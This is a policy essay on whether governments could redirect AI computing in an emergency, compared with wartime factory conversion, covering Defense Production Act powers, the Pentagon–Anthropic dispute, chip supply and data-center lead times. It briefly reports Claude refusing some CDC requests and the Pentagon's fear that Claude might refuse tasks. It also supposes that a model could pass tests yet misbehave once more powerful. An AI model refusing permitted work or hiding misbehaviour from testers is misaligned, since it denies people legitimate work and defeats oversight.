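Developers already have a general method for building more capable AI. They train models with more computing and better data, then let them practice difficult tasks. They can measure progress on tests of coding, mathematics and other skills. They also compete for all the accelerators they can get, so building more capable AI could use far more computing at present than the other purposes could. Berg and Ho expect pooling American computing to gain a year, which gives some idea of the benefit.

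Even here, there is no settled design. If there were, a developer could spend nearly all its research computing on one final training run. Epoch AI found that final runs use only a small share, which suggests that most of the work is finding out what to train and how. A state would still have an obvious first step, which is to give the developers more machines and let them continue.

A government that redirects computing in the name of safety will have a problem if it pools the machines before deciding what to do with them, because the easiest way to use them will be to build a more capable model. The staff would already know the work, and nobody would need to invent a new measure of success.

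### Wartime designs that kept changing

Wartime factories had a known product to switch to, even though its design was not settled. Aircraft designs changed throughout the war as crews reported faults and asked for better guns, armor and radios. American factories partly avoided the problem by building a batch of aircraft to one design and sending the finished planes to separate modification centers for the latest changes. A bomber with new gun turrets was still recognizably the same bomber, and test pilots could quickly find out whether a change worked. Alignment research on known failures is similar, since the agents in Chen and colleagues' study could change a training method and see the new score within hours.

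The atomic bomb is a stronger counterexample. When the US Army took over the project in 1942, nobody had a proven bomb design or a factory that could make enough explosive material. The government built plants for several production methods at the same time. In the summer of 1944, scientists at Los Alamos learned that plutonium made in reactors would not work in a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of material into another. The laboratory reorganized its staff around implosion, which uses ordinary explosives to squeeze the plutonium, and successfully tested a bomb in July 1945.

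A state can therefore redirect researchers effectively without a finished design, so the lack of one is not enough to show that redirection would be slower. Alignment researchers could also pursue several approaches at once and drop those that fail. The Manhattan Project could start producing uranium and plutonium before it knew exactly how the bomb would work. Computing is a rough equivalent for alignment, because most experimental approaches need it and a state could gather it before choosing among them.

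The Manhattan Project's physicists could tell whether they had succeeded by exploding a device in the desert and measuring the result. Alignment researchers have no comparable experiment for future AI systems that may understand more than their testers. A model might pass every available test and still behave badly once it had more power or faced a new situation. More computing would let researchers try more ideas, but without a better test they might not recognize the one that worked.

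## Private owners and the power to compel them

Private companies own most of the computers and models that a government might want in an emergency. Ford, Chrysler and General Motors also stayed private throughout the war, so the comparison depends on what governments could do then, and can do now, to make owners cooperate.

### How the US government moved owners in the 1940s

In May 1940, President Franklin Roosevelt appointed seven people to a defense advisory commission, with Knudsen in charge of industrial production. The commission had no chairman, and nobody on it could sign a weapons contract or order a company to give up civilian work. A year later, when Knudsen ran a successor agency with somewhat more authority, he was still bargaining with the carmakers over how many cars to build.

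The government first offered companies financial incentives. Many companies feared that new plants would stand empty after the war, and in the summer of 1940 some aircraft makers put off signing contracts until Congress had settled how it would tax them. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote in his diary that "you have got to let business make money out of the process". In October, Congress let companies deduct the cost of a defense plant from their taxable profits over five years instead of about 20. For a $10 million plant, this raised the yearly deduction from $500,000 to $2 million. The same law suspended limits on profits from warships and military aircraft.

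The government also took over much of the risk. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, it repaid a company's approved costs and added a fixed sum, so a carmaker could try an unfamiliar weapon with little danger of losing money. The Defense Plant Corporation, a government body founded in August 1940, paid for factories, including Willow Run, and leased them to the companies that ran them. Public money covered about two-thirds of the cost of new industrial plant built for the war.

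From September 1940, the government could also place compulsory orders for anything a company normally made or could make. If the owner refused, the government could take over the plant, and the owner risked up to three years in prison. Officials seldom needed this power to get weapons. They needed it even less after early 1942, when the War Production Board stopped the production of cars and then of many other civilian goods, which left car plants with little work other than war orders.

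The government seized several dozen plants and businesses, mostly because of labor disputes. In June 1941, the army took over North American Aviation's factory in Inglewood, California, where a strike had stopped aircraft production, and returned it within a month. In 1944, soldiers carried the head of the retailer Montgomery Ward out of his office after he defied the government's labor board. These were requisitions, like the railway takeovers of the First World War. The aircraft workers went back to building the same aircraft, so the seizures are poor evidence that a state can force an unwilling owner to make something new.

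### What a president can order today

The Defense Production Act gives the president three main tools for directing companies.

A priority order, or "rated order", goes ahead of a company's other work. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier normally has up to 15 working days to accept or reject one, or 10 for the most urgent military programs, though in some emergencies it has only hours. Willfully refusing a valid order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The Defense Production Act also protects a company that obeys from being sued for damages by customers whose orders it can't fill as a result. An AI developer that moved machines from commercial customers to a rated order would need that protection.

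Allocation goes further and lets the president decide how to distribute materials, services and facilities. The government used it in the Korean War to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian production (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). It has barely used the power since, apart from redirecting medical supplies during the pandemic, so courts have said little about its limits.

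The third tool is a voluntary agreement, which lets competitors work together without breaking antitrust law. The government has to consult the companies and antitrust officials first, which takes time. An agreement on COVID-19 medical supplies took effect only in August 2020, five months after the national emergency began. By then the supercomputing consortium, a looser arrangement, had been running projects for months.

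Compulsion can work quickly when a company already wants to help. On March 27, 2020, President Trump ordered his health department to use the Defense Production Act to make General Motors build ventilators. GM had already begun to prepare a plant in Indiana with Ventec, which had a working design. The government signed a contract for 30,000 ventilators on April 8. GM shipped the first ones three weeks after the president's order and completed the contract around the end of August, about five months after the order. The president's order may have sped up the contract, but it did not prompt GM's preparations.

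Presidents often use the Defense Production Act to pay companies instead of commanding them. In October 2026, Trump invoked it to spend $150 million on expanding fuel production. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* said that American refineries had no spare capacity and would need months to bring units back into service. A lack of spare capacity would be less of a problem for an AI developer, which could stop other work to fill a government order.

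The president may soon lose some of these powers. ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* reports that a temporary budget law extended the Defense Production Act past its previous expiry date, September 30, 2026. The extension ends with the budget law, on December 11 at the latest, according to *Division A*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the law's provisions. If Congress does nothing, the powers to set priorities and allocate will lapse, though the provisions on voluntary agreements are permanent.

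Congress will probably renew the act in some form. It extended the act for five years in 2014 and for six in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. In April, a House committee approved a pending bill to revise the act by a vote of 41 to 0, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. But even a lapse of a few weeks would matter if the emergency came during it.

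### Computing time, model weights and changes to a model

Congress wrote the act with steel mills and tank factories in mind. How well it fits AI depends on what the government orders. The table applies Rozenshtein's central test, which is whether the government wants a product the company already sells. He does not discuss handing over model weights, so that row extends his argument.

| What the government wants | Its best legal argument | The owner's best objection |
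|---|---|---|
| Computing time, or a model already on sale | A priority order covers existing services | Few, if the government accepts the usual terms |
| The same model without limits on its use | The president may allocate services on the conditions he chooses | The company sells the model to nobody on those terms |
| A copy of the weights | Weights are technical information that the president may allocate | The company sells access to the model but not the file |
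| A retrained model | The act covers some development of critical technology | This is a new product, and the order may violate free speech |

The government can most easily use the act to get faster access to an existing service, which Rozenshtein describes as the act's everyday use, including for software. The government would move to the front of the queue and pay for what it used. Renting several thousand machines from a cloud company looks similar, although an order large enough to close the company's other services would invite a legal challenge.

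Removing limits on use is much harder to classify. The government could argue that a model with the same weights is the same product, whatever the contract allows. The company could reply that its limits are part of the service. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation slightly favors the government, but he quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who thinks neither side has "a slam dunk".

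The government's legal case is weakest when it tries to force a company to retrain a model. The Defense Production Act's rules normally let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, and courts are wary when officials claim broad powers under vague laws. A company could also argue that its choices in training a model are a form of speech. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused to order this in 2016, and in the best-known case the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts had settled the question. Both cases involved a different law, which gave the government less power than the Defense Production Act does.

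Wartime officials had clearer authority because the 1940 law expressly covered products that a company could make but did not. Congress could write a similar rule for AI, and it can move fast when both chambers agree. Without such a rule, the government has good legal tools for getting more work from an existing model, but it probably needs the developer's consent to change the model itself.

### The steel mills and the duty to pay

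The president also cannot seize a company just because the need is urgent. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He relied on his general powers as president rather than on a law passed by Congress. A district judge ruled against him three weeks later, and the Supreme Court agreed on June 2, by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

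Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the case has become the usual guide to such disputes. He reasoned that a president has the most power when Congress has authorized an action, less certain power when Congress is silent, and the least when he acts against its wishes. A priority order for computing time would fall in the first category. Seizing a data center without a statute might fall in the last, because Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. Another law lets the government take over plants that refuse military orders in wartime or when war is imminent, but it isn't clear whether that law covers data centers.

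Truman lost the case, but he held the mills for 55 days because the higher courts let the government keep them during the appeals. A government that took over a data center in the same way might get almost eight weeks of work from it, enough to search a great deal of software for security flaws. The owner might stop the government sooner than the steel companies did, though. Rozenshtein expects a developer to obey an order under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend it, which a judge can do within days.

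The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes, though it can usually pay afterward. In 1951 the Supreme Court made the government cover the losses from running a coal mine it had seized during the war. In 1984 the court held that trade secrets can count as property too, which would help a developer claim payment for its model weights.

The cost of renting computing would be manageable. At the rate Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026, 30 percent of its computing would cost about $450 million a month. Compensating the owner for lost customers could cost far more, and there is no agreed way to value a copy of a leading model. Disputes over compensation would affect the final price and the owner's willingness to cooperate, but they need not delay the work.

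### China's powers and how it has used them

Chinese officials have fewer legal obstacles. Under the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010, the state can requisition civilian equipment and facilities once the legislature's standing committee has decided to mobilize, but the state must compensate the owners. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies and citizens to assist intelligence work. Owners are unlikely to persuade a Chinese court to block an order that the leadership wants.

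China has blocked private companies' plans and services at short notice. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. In 2021, they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi four days after the company sold shares in New York. These cases show the state's strong hold on private owners, but stopping an app or a share sale doesn't require a company to make anything new.

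Face mask production in early 2020 is a better comparison with wartime conversion. Carmakers and electronics companies set up mask lines, and according to official figures, China's output reached 116 million a day by the end of February, about 12 times its level at the start of the month. The government promised to buy surplus masks, so it used money as well as orders. Masks are also very simple products. Local requisition went less smoothly. The city of Dali seized a shipment of masks bound for Chongqing, and higher officials made the city return them and punished those responsible.

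An AI company that complies with official pressure can still be held up by technical problems. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The company ran into persistent technical problems, went back to Nvidia chips for training, and had to delay the model. The report relied on unnamed sources, but the difficulty is plausible because moving a model between types of chip takes a lot of work.

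China is not publicly known to have used its mobilization law to take over an AI developer's computers. Its legal advantage over the United States would matter most if American owners fought an order, and much less if the slowest step were adapting software or securing a site.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The closest American test was a dispute over how the Pentagon could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Claude Gov, the version for national security work, had fewer restrictions than the commercial one, but the contract still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District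 Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

#### From ultimatum to exclusion

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Experts told the Associated Press that nobody had used the act to dictate a company's terms of service or to make it supply a product it considered unsafe.

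Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The Pentagon's spokesman repeated the deadline the same day but threatened only to end the partnership and apply the designation. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. But Hegseth announced that the military would have six months to make the change and that Anthropic would continue to serve it during that time, Lawfare reported.

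Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3 under two laws. The two sides still kept exchanging draft contracts, and the Pentagon wrote that they were "very close". It also kept using Claude. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost that relays CNBC's reporting, says the model supported American operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed.

#### Two courts, two answers

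Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend one of the designations while it considered the case. The judges weighed possible financial harm to one company against the danger of interfering with military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

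On August 27, the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. It threw out the other designation and permanently barred the government from enforcing it. But on September 25, the Washington appeals court upheld the first designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the two laws define the risk differently. The law in the California case requires a hostile motive. The appeals court held that the other law does not, so a reasonable fear that Claude might refuse a task during an operation was enough.

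On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and by November 20 the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018. Emil Michael said on November 20 that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", which leaves room for other uses.

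#### What the dispute tells a government in a hurry

The dispute shows that an owner may resist even a serious threat. Anthropic didn't give in, though it later told the court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. The Pentagon chose to exclude the company instead of compelling it. The government never issued an order under the Defense Production Act, so the dispute doesn't show whether one would have worked.

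The district court found that Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov nor enforce its restrictions by technical means. In principle, officials who already had a working copy could therefore have broken the contract and dealt with the lawsuit later. But they would still have depended on Anthropic for new versions, and the model would still have refused whatever it had learned to refuse in training. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help resolve the problem.

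The government could exclude Anthropic because other companies were willing to replace it, but the switch was slow. The Pentagon was working toward a final deadline of September 30, seven months after Trump's order, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. A supplier without the right clearance would take longer to bring in. Anthropic's clearance for top secret work took 18 months of vetting.

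The lawsuits, by contrast, did little to delay the replacement. The California judgment came 171 days after Anthropic sued, and the appeals court's came 200 days after, when most of the work had already moved. Courts can delay a state for a long time only if they suspend its orders at the start. The same would apply to an order to hand over computing, although judges might be quicker to suspend an order that forced a company to act than one that ended its contracts.

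### Agreements made before the emergency

A government can avoid much of this trouble if owners agree in advance to help. Airlines have done so since the 1950s through the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. They promise aircraft and crews to the military for emergencies and in return can compete for its peacetime transport business. The military can activate the fleet in three stages, with the third for the largest emergencies. Once it assigns a mission, an airline has 24 hours to provide the aircraft in the first two stages and 48 hours in the third.

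The US military has activated the Civil Reserve Air Fleet only three times, for the Gulf War, the invasion of Iraq and the evacuation of Afghanistan. In August 2021 it called up 18 aircraft from six airlines to carry evacuees onward from bases outside Afghanistan. The system is fast because airlines agree to the terms beforehand and do familiar work with their own crews. A similar agreement for AI computing could most easily cover inference, since a company could keep running its own model on its own machines and change only whose tasks came first.

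The COVID-19 consortium led a group of federal agencies to publish a blueprint in October 2021 for a National Strategic Computing Reserve, which would sign up experts and owners of computers, software and data before the next crisis. The reserve remains a proposal. A version for frontier AI would have to settle which jobs stop first, what the government pays and how to protect its data. It would also need to specify which uses the owner may refuse, or the Anthropic dispute could recur during an emergency.

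The Genesis Mission is a federal program to speed up science with AI, and its timetable gives a rough idea of how long a new partnership takes. Trump's order of November 24, 2025 gave the Department of Energy 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to list the available computing, and 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to demonstrate a first working version of a shared platform on at least one challenge.

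The department moved quickly on the parts that needed only signatures and plans. Within 24 days it had agreements with 24 organizations, including the main AI developers, and on day 80 it published a list of 26 challenges. The agreements expressed an intention to work together but did not give the government a fixed amount of computing. Even with willing partners, the program's schedule allowed nine months to apply the platform to a single problem. Because this was not an emergency program, it is better evidence of ordinary government speed than of the shortest possible lead time.

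The White House accord of September 29, 2026, is also voluntary. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers the companies' internal controls on their own AI, outside auditors and board oversight, but nobody can enforce it in court. It might help a government learn about a danger sooner. A government that also wanted the companies' computers would need a separate agreement or a legal order.

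#### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

A voluntary promise can fail even when the owner makes it to its own staff. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on aligning superintelligent AI and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team about ten months after announcing it.

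When he left, Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never came close to giving it the promised 20 percent. OpenAI did not publish figures that would settle the matter. Because the promise covered four years, the company could have argued that it still had time to make up the difference, but the team no longer existed.

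The 20 percent pledge applied only to computing that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would have become a smaller share as the company grew. If total capacity tripled each year, that fixed amount would fall from 20 percent of the total to about 2 percent in two years. The pledge also had no yearly schedule and no outside auditor. An agreement to reserve a share of a company's computing for government use would have to specify the date of measurement, the number of machine-hours and who checks them.

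### Whether a few large owners make redirection faster

A few developers use much of the world's AI computing, so a government could reach a large share of it by negotiating with those companies. In 1942 the US government had to deal with the big carmakers and thousands of smaller manufacturers. Fewer owners should mean fewer contracts, fewer kinds of software and fewer security checks.

But each refusal matters more when there are few owners. How much more depends on whether the government needs one of them or all of them. Suppose that there are five developers and that each has an 80 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that all five agree is

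0.8⁵ ≈ 33 percent,

while the chance that at least one agrees is

1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 99.97 percent.

The Pentagon needed only one willing supplier, because it wanted a capable model and several companies could provide one. A government that wanted to pool everyone's computing, as in *AI 2027*, would need every company to comply. So would a government that wanted to stop all dangerous training, because a single company that carried on could defeat the purpose.

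Owners watch one another and do not decide independently. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, as did several technology trade groups. But rival companies weakened Anthropic's position by signing agreements with the Pentagon during the dispute. The September ruling may make future refusals rarer, since the government could use the same law against other American suppliers whose restrictions get in its way, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

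Large developers also depend less on government money than arms makers do. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about a day and a half of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026. In November the company raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing despite the ban, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The government could offer far more than it did, and it has begun to buy stakes in companies it considers strategic, such as 15 percent of the rare-earth producer MP Materials for $400 million. Press (2026) argues in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department’s Equity Stakes* that the legal grounds for this are weak. The same sum would also buy little influence over a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

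Like AI developers today, the carmakers of 1940 had a booming civilian business, and they converted quickly only after the government shut it down. A state could do the same to AI developers by restricting commercial use of their models, and unlike a carmaker in 1942, a developer could start on the government's work the same day. But the restriction would cut off the thousands of organizations that rely on those models, so a government would probably not risk this without a visible emergency like the attack on Pearl Harbor.

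## Foreign sites, imported chips and the limits of the existing stock

Some of the computers a government might want are in other countries, where it has less power over owners, and nearly all the computers it might want contain chips made abroad. People who argue that redirection would be slower than wartime conversion cite both facts as causes of delay. But imports matter far less if the state uses the computers it already has than if it wants more.

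### What an installed accelerator still needs

A converted factory needed a constant supply of materials, and a tank plant without steel soon stopped. Most American rubber came from plantations in the Far East until the war with Japan cut them off. Rockoff (2016) reports in *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model* that by 1945 the country used only about 14 percent as much natural rubber as in 1941.

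Installed accelerators are a stock that can run without using up imported material. They need only electricity, cooling and occasional spare parts. Their nearest wartime equivalent was the tires already on American cars. The government could not quickly replace those tires, so it rationed gasoline to make people drive less and the tires last longer.

Accelerators wear out slowly. Meta reported that faults in GPUs and their memory interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model about 200 times in 54 days, on a cluster of 16,384 H100 GPUs. If every fault had destroyed a GPU, the cluster would have lost about 8 percent of its GPUs in a year. The real loss was probably smaller, because technicians can reset or repair many faulty GPUs. Companies replace their chips every three to six years, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Phillips-Robins,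 Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). But a chip that is no longer worth its electricity in peacetime could still be used in an emergency.

The larger cost of losing imports is the growth that a country would miss. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Suppose that a country's whole stock normally grows at that rate, that all imports stop, and that 8 percent of its chips fail each year. After *t* months,

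computing power as a share of its normal level = (0.92 / 2.5)^(*t* / 12).

| Time since imports stopped | Surviving stock (100 at the start) | Stock with normal imports | Surviving stock as a share of normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 99 | 108 | 92% |
| 3 months | 98 | 126 | 78% |
| 6 months | 96 | 158 | 61% |
| 1 year | 92 | 250 | 37% |

A state that only wanted to search its software for flaws could manage without imported chips for a year, because it would still have 92 percent of its machines. But a state trying to keep up with a rival that still received new chips would have a fifth less computing power than it needed after about three months, and half less after about eight.

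After chip imports stopped, a country could keep adding computing power for a while by installing chips that had already arrived. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold chips worldwide with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100 GPUs, of which the equivalent of about 16 million were running. The estimate assumes a delay of one quarter between sale and use. If a country had a similar reserve within its borders, its computing power could keep growing for about three months after imports stopped.

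### Where the machines are and who owns them

Epoch AI estimates from customs and production records that about 72 percent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The American share reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, a Banyan Hill investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's figures. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share of the world's high-performance AI computing at less than 5 percent in 2025.

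Ownership is just as concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that Google alone held about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, so a government that wanted the hardware might have to deal with those companies as well as the developers.

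Foreign sites are a minor obstacle for the United States because most of the machines it might want are at home, and a few American companies own most of the world's supply. China is in a weaker position. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of the computing power available to China in November 2026 is in data centers abroad, which Chinese companies use over the internet.

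#### Machines on the wrong side of a border

A government can give a domestic company orders about the machines it owns abroad, and the company's engineers can often carry them out remotely. But the host country can cut off the electricity or the network, or seize the building, so the arrangement works only while the host tolerates it. A close ally probably would if the emergency threatened both countries.

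Foreign sites are also harder to defend. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Such an attack can destroy in a day computing hardware that would otherwise have lasted for years.

When foreigners own machines on a state's soil, the state controls the building and the power supply, but the owner controls the software. In March 1918 the United States took over 87 Dutch merchant ships in its ports and put American crews aboard, who could run them. A foreign cloud company, however, could lock its accounts and withdraw its engineers, leaving the government to install its own software on unfamiliar machines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that the government would not automatically get the models that had run there either.

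The owner's home country may also retaliate. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. It gained legal control at once, but the company still depended on its Chinese operations, which packaged most of its chips. China responded within days by blocking exports from those operations. Carmakers in several countries soon warned of shortages, and the Dutch government suspended its order after about seven weeks.

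States can influence foreign data centers through the supply of new chips, too. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a license to supply chips to any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Existing providers have 90 days to obtain a license or face restrictions on future exports. ChinaTalk estimates that rented clusters supply a third of the computing that China can use to train its most advanced models, equal to roughly 1.2 million H100s. It also doubts that the department will enforce the rule. Even under strict enforcement, an owner that defied the rule would keep its installed chips, so the threat would limit its growth more than its current work.

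#### States with little to redirect

Some rich countries have almost no AI computing to redirect. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major, publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Even a government with the legal power to take over every AI data center there would gain very little by doing so.

Such a state would have to rent machines or ask an ally for them. The ally might need them for the same emergency and could serve its own government first. A prior agreement would help, but the country with the machines could still break it.

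A small state could still act on its own if a university or government laboratory had the few machines needed to run an open model. It could use the model to check the most important public software, but it could not run thousands of agents at once or train a leading model. That would require new data centers, which take years to build.

### Epoch AI's estimate of an American national project

Pooling existing machines and adding new ones would give very different gains. In an estimate covering both, published by Epoch AI in July 2025, Berg and Ho ask how large a training run the United States could complete by the end of 2027 if the government pooled private computing power and spent the same share of national income as it did on the Apollo program. They assume ample money and political support, so they are estimating what is physically possible rather than predicting what a government will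 do.

On their assumptions, the project spends $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 percent going to hardware. One dollar of H100 provides 2.2 × 10¹⁰ calculations a second at ordinary training precision, and this improves by 30 percent a year. The chips work at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, but use less precise numbers that double the rate. A run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, then gives

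0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × (2.44 × 10¹¹) × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations.

Berg and Ho then estimate the same quantity from Nvidia's sales. If sales kept growing on trend and the American share stayed the same, the United States would have about 27 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations. They settle on 2 × 10²⁹, roughly 10,000 times the number used to train GPT-4 and 500 times the largest training run known in mid-2025. A run of that size would be about two years ahead of the trend.

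Pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power. In the trend Berg and Ho use, the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, so they value pooling at about one year of progress. The rest of the gain requires new chips. Pooling would yield less if engineers could not make different companies' machines work together on one run.

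The project would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity at a single site, more than New York City's average use of 5.7. Berg and Ho thought this was achievable. American companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired power in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first.

#### A war over Taiwan

Berg and Ho warn that a war over Taiwan might both prompt a national project and leave Nvidia unable to supply the hardware. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. In such a war, the project could still gain from pooling existing chips, but it would lose much of the benefit of new ones. Berg and Ho also note that developers do smaller trial runs before a very large one, and that these take time however many chips are available.

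China also relies on foreign chips and parts, so a war would not necessarily leave the United States behind it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in semiconductor supply, though this figure covers the whole economy, not just AI. China makes its own AI chips, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If neither country could import chips, the existing stock would matter for much longer than the table above suggests, because neither country could add to its stock quickly.

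#### What companies have built since

Ordinary investment has already supplied much of the computing Berg and Ho expected from a national project. If the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 grow 2.5-fold in 2026, the world will have about 40 million by the end of the year. The American share, at 72 percent, would be about 29 million. The United States would then pass 27 million about a year earlier than Berg and Ho assumed.

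Companies have spread those chips across many sites. The largest AI data center had the equivalent of 300,000 H100s in June 2025, and the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the largest site would have about six million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, less than a quarter of what Berg and Ho's single run needs. A government could still gain a lot by pooling machines, but it would have to link many sites or limit itself to work that can run separately at each one.

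### Chips, transformers and turbines

A state that needs more chips than it already has must wait, and money and legal orders can shorten the wait only slightly. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, argues in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) that chip production now limits AI computing and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. An AI chip also needs specialized memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a supply chain under increasing strain. The US government could order Nvidia to serve it first, but other buyers would then receive fewer chips.

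Electrical equipment is also scarce. In North America, large transformers, which change the voltage of the current, now take more than two years on average to arrive, and sometimes five, compared with one before the pandemic. Manufacturers build each to order, and the United States imports most of its supply. Gas turbines can power a data center without waiting for the grid, but industry analysts told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that large ones take two to three years or more to arrive. GE Vernova, one of the biggest makers, says it has sold out through 2028. Smaller turbines arrive sooner.

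Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has called power a bigger problem than chips, while the Center for a New American Security emphasizes chips more than power. A new data center needs both, so its lead time depends on whichever arrives later.

#### Carnegie's timelines for new data centers

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate how long a 100-megawatt AI data center takes from approval to its first working chips. They assume that it reaches full operation 12 months later:

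| Country | Approval to first operation | Approval to full operation |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 months | 34 months |
| United States | 24 months | 36 months |
| United Kingdom | 34 months | 46 months |
| South Korea | 40 months | 52 months |
| Germany | 42 months | 54 months |

The estimates are rough and are based on completed projects, announced schedules and judgment. They leave out early planning and land permits, and the figure for the Emirates does not include the effects of the war with Iran. The American figure is the average of two estimates, 18 months for sites with their own power and 30 months for sites that wait for a grid connection.

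A typical American data center takes about three years to reach full operation, as Ford's Willow Run bomber plant did, so expansion for AI is no faster than wartime expansion was. The best projects are faster. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say in one passage that the first phase of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, took 13 months, and in another that it took about 16. The original Colossus 1 cluster took just over four months. Its builder put it in a disused appliance factory in Memphis and ran gas turbines before receiving formal air permits. Using an existing building and not waiting for the permits saved a great deal of time, but the company also needed the chips.

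#### The orders of April 2026

The US government has begun to treat the shortage of electrical equipment as a defense problem. President Trump found in the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), issued on April 20, that the country's capacity to produce and install large-scale grid equipment was "dangerously limited". He blamed foreign competition, long lead times and too much reliance on imports. The order lets the Energy Department buy equipment, promise future purchases and help pay for new production of transformers, circuit breakers, transmission lines and the special steel used in transformers. The White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (2026), issued the same day, covers large energy projects.

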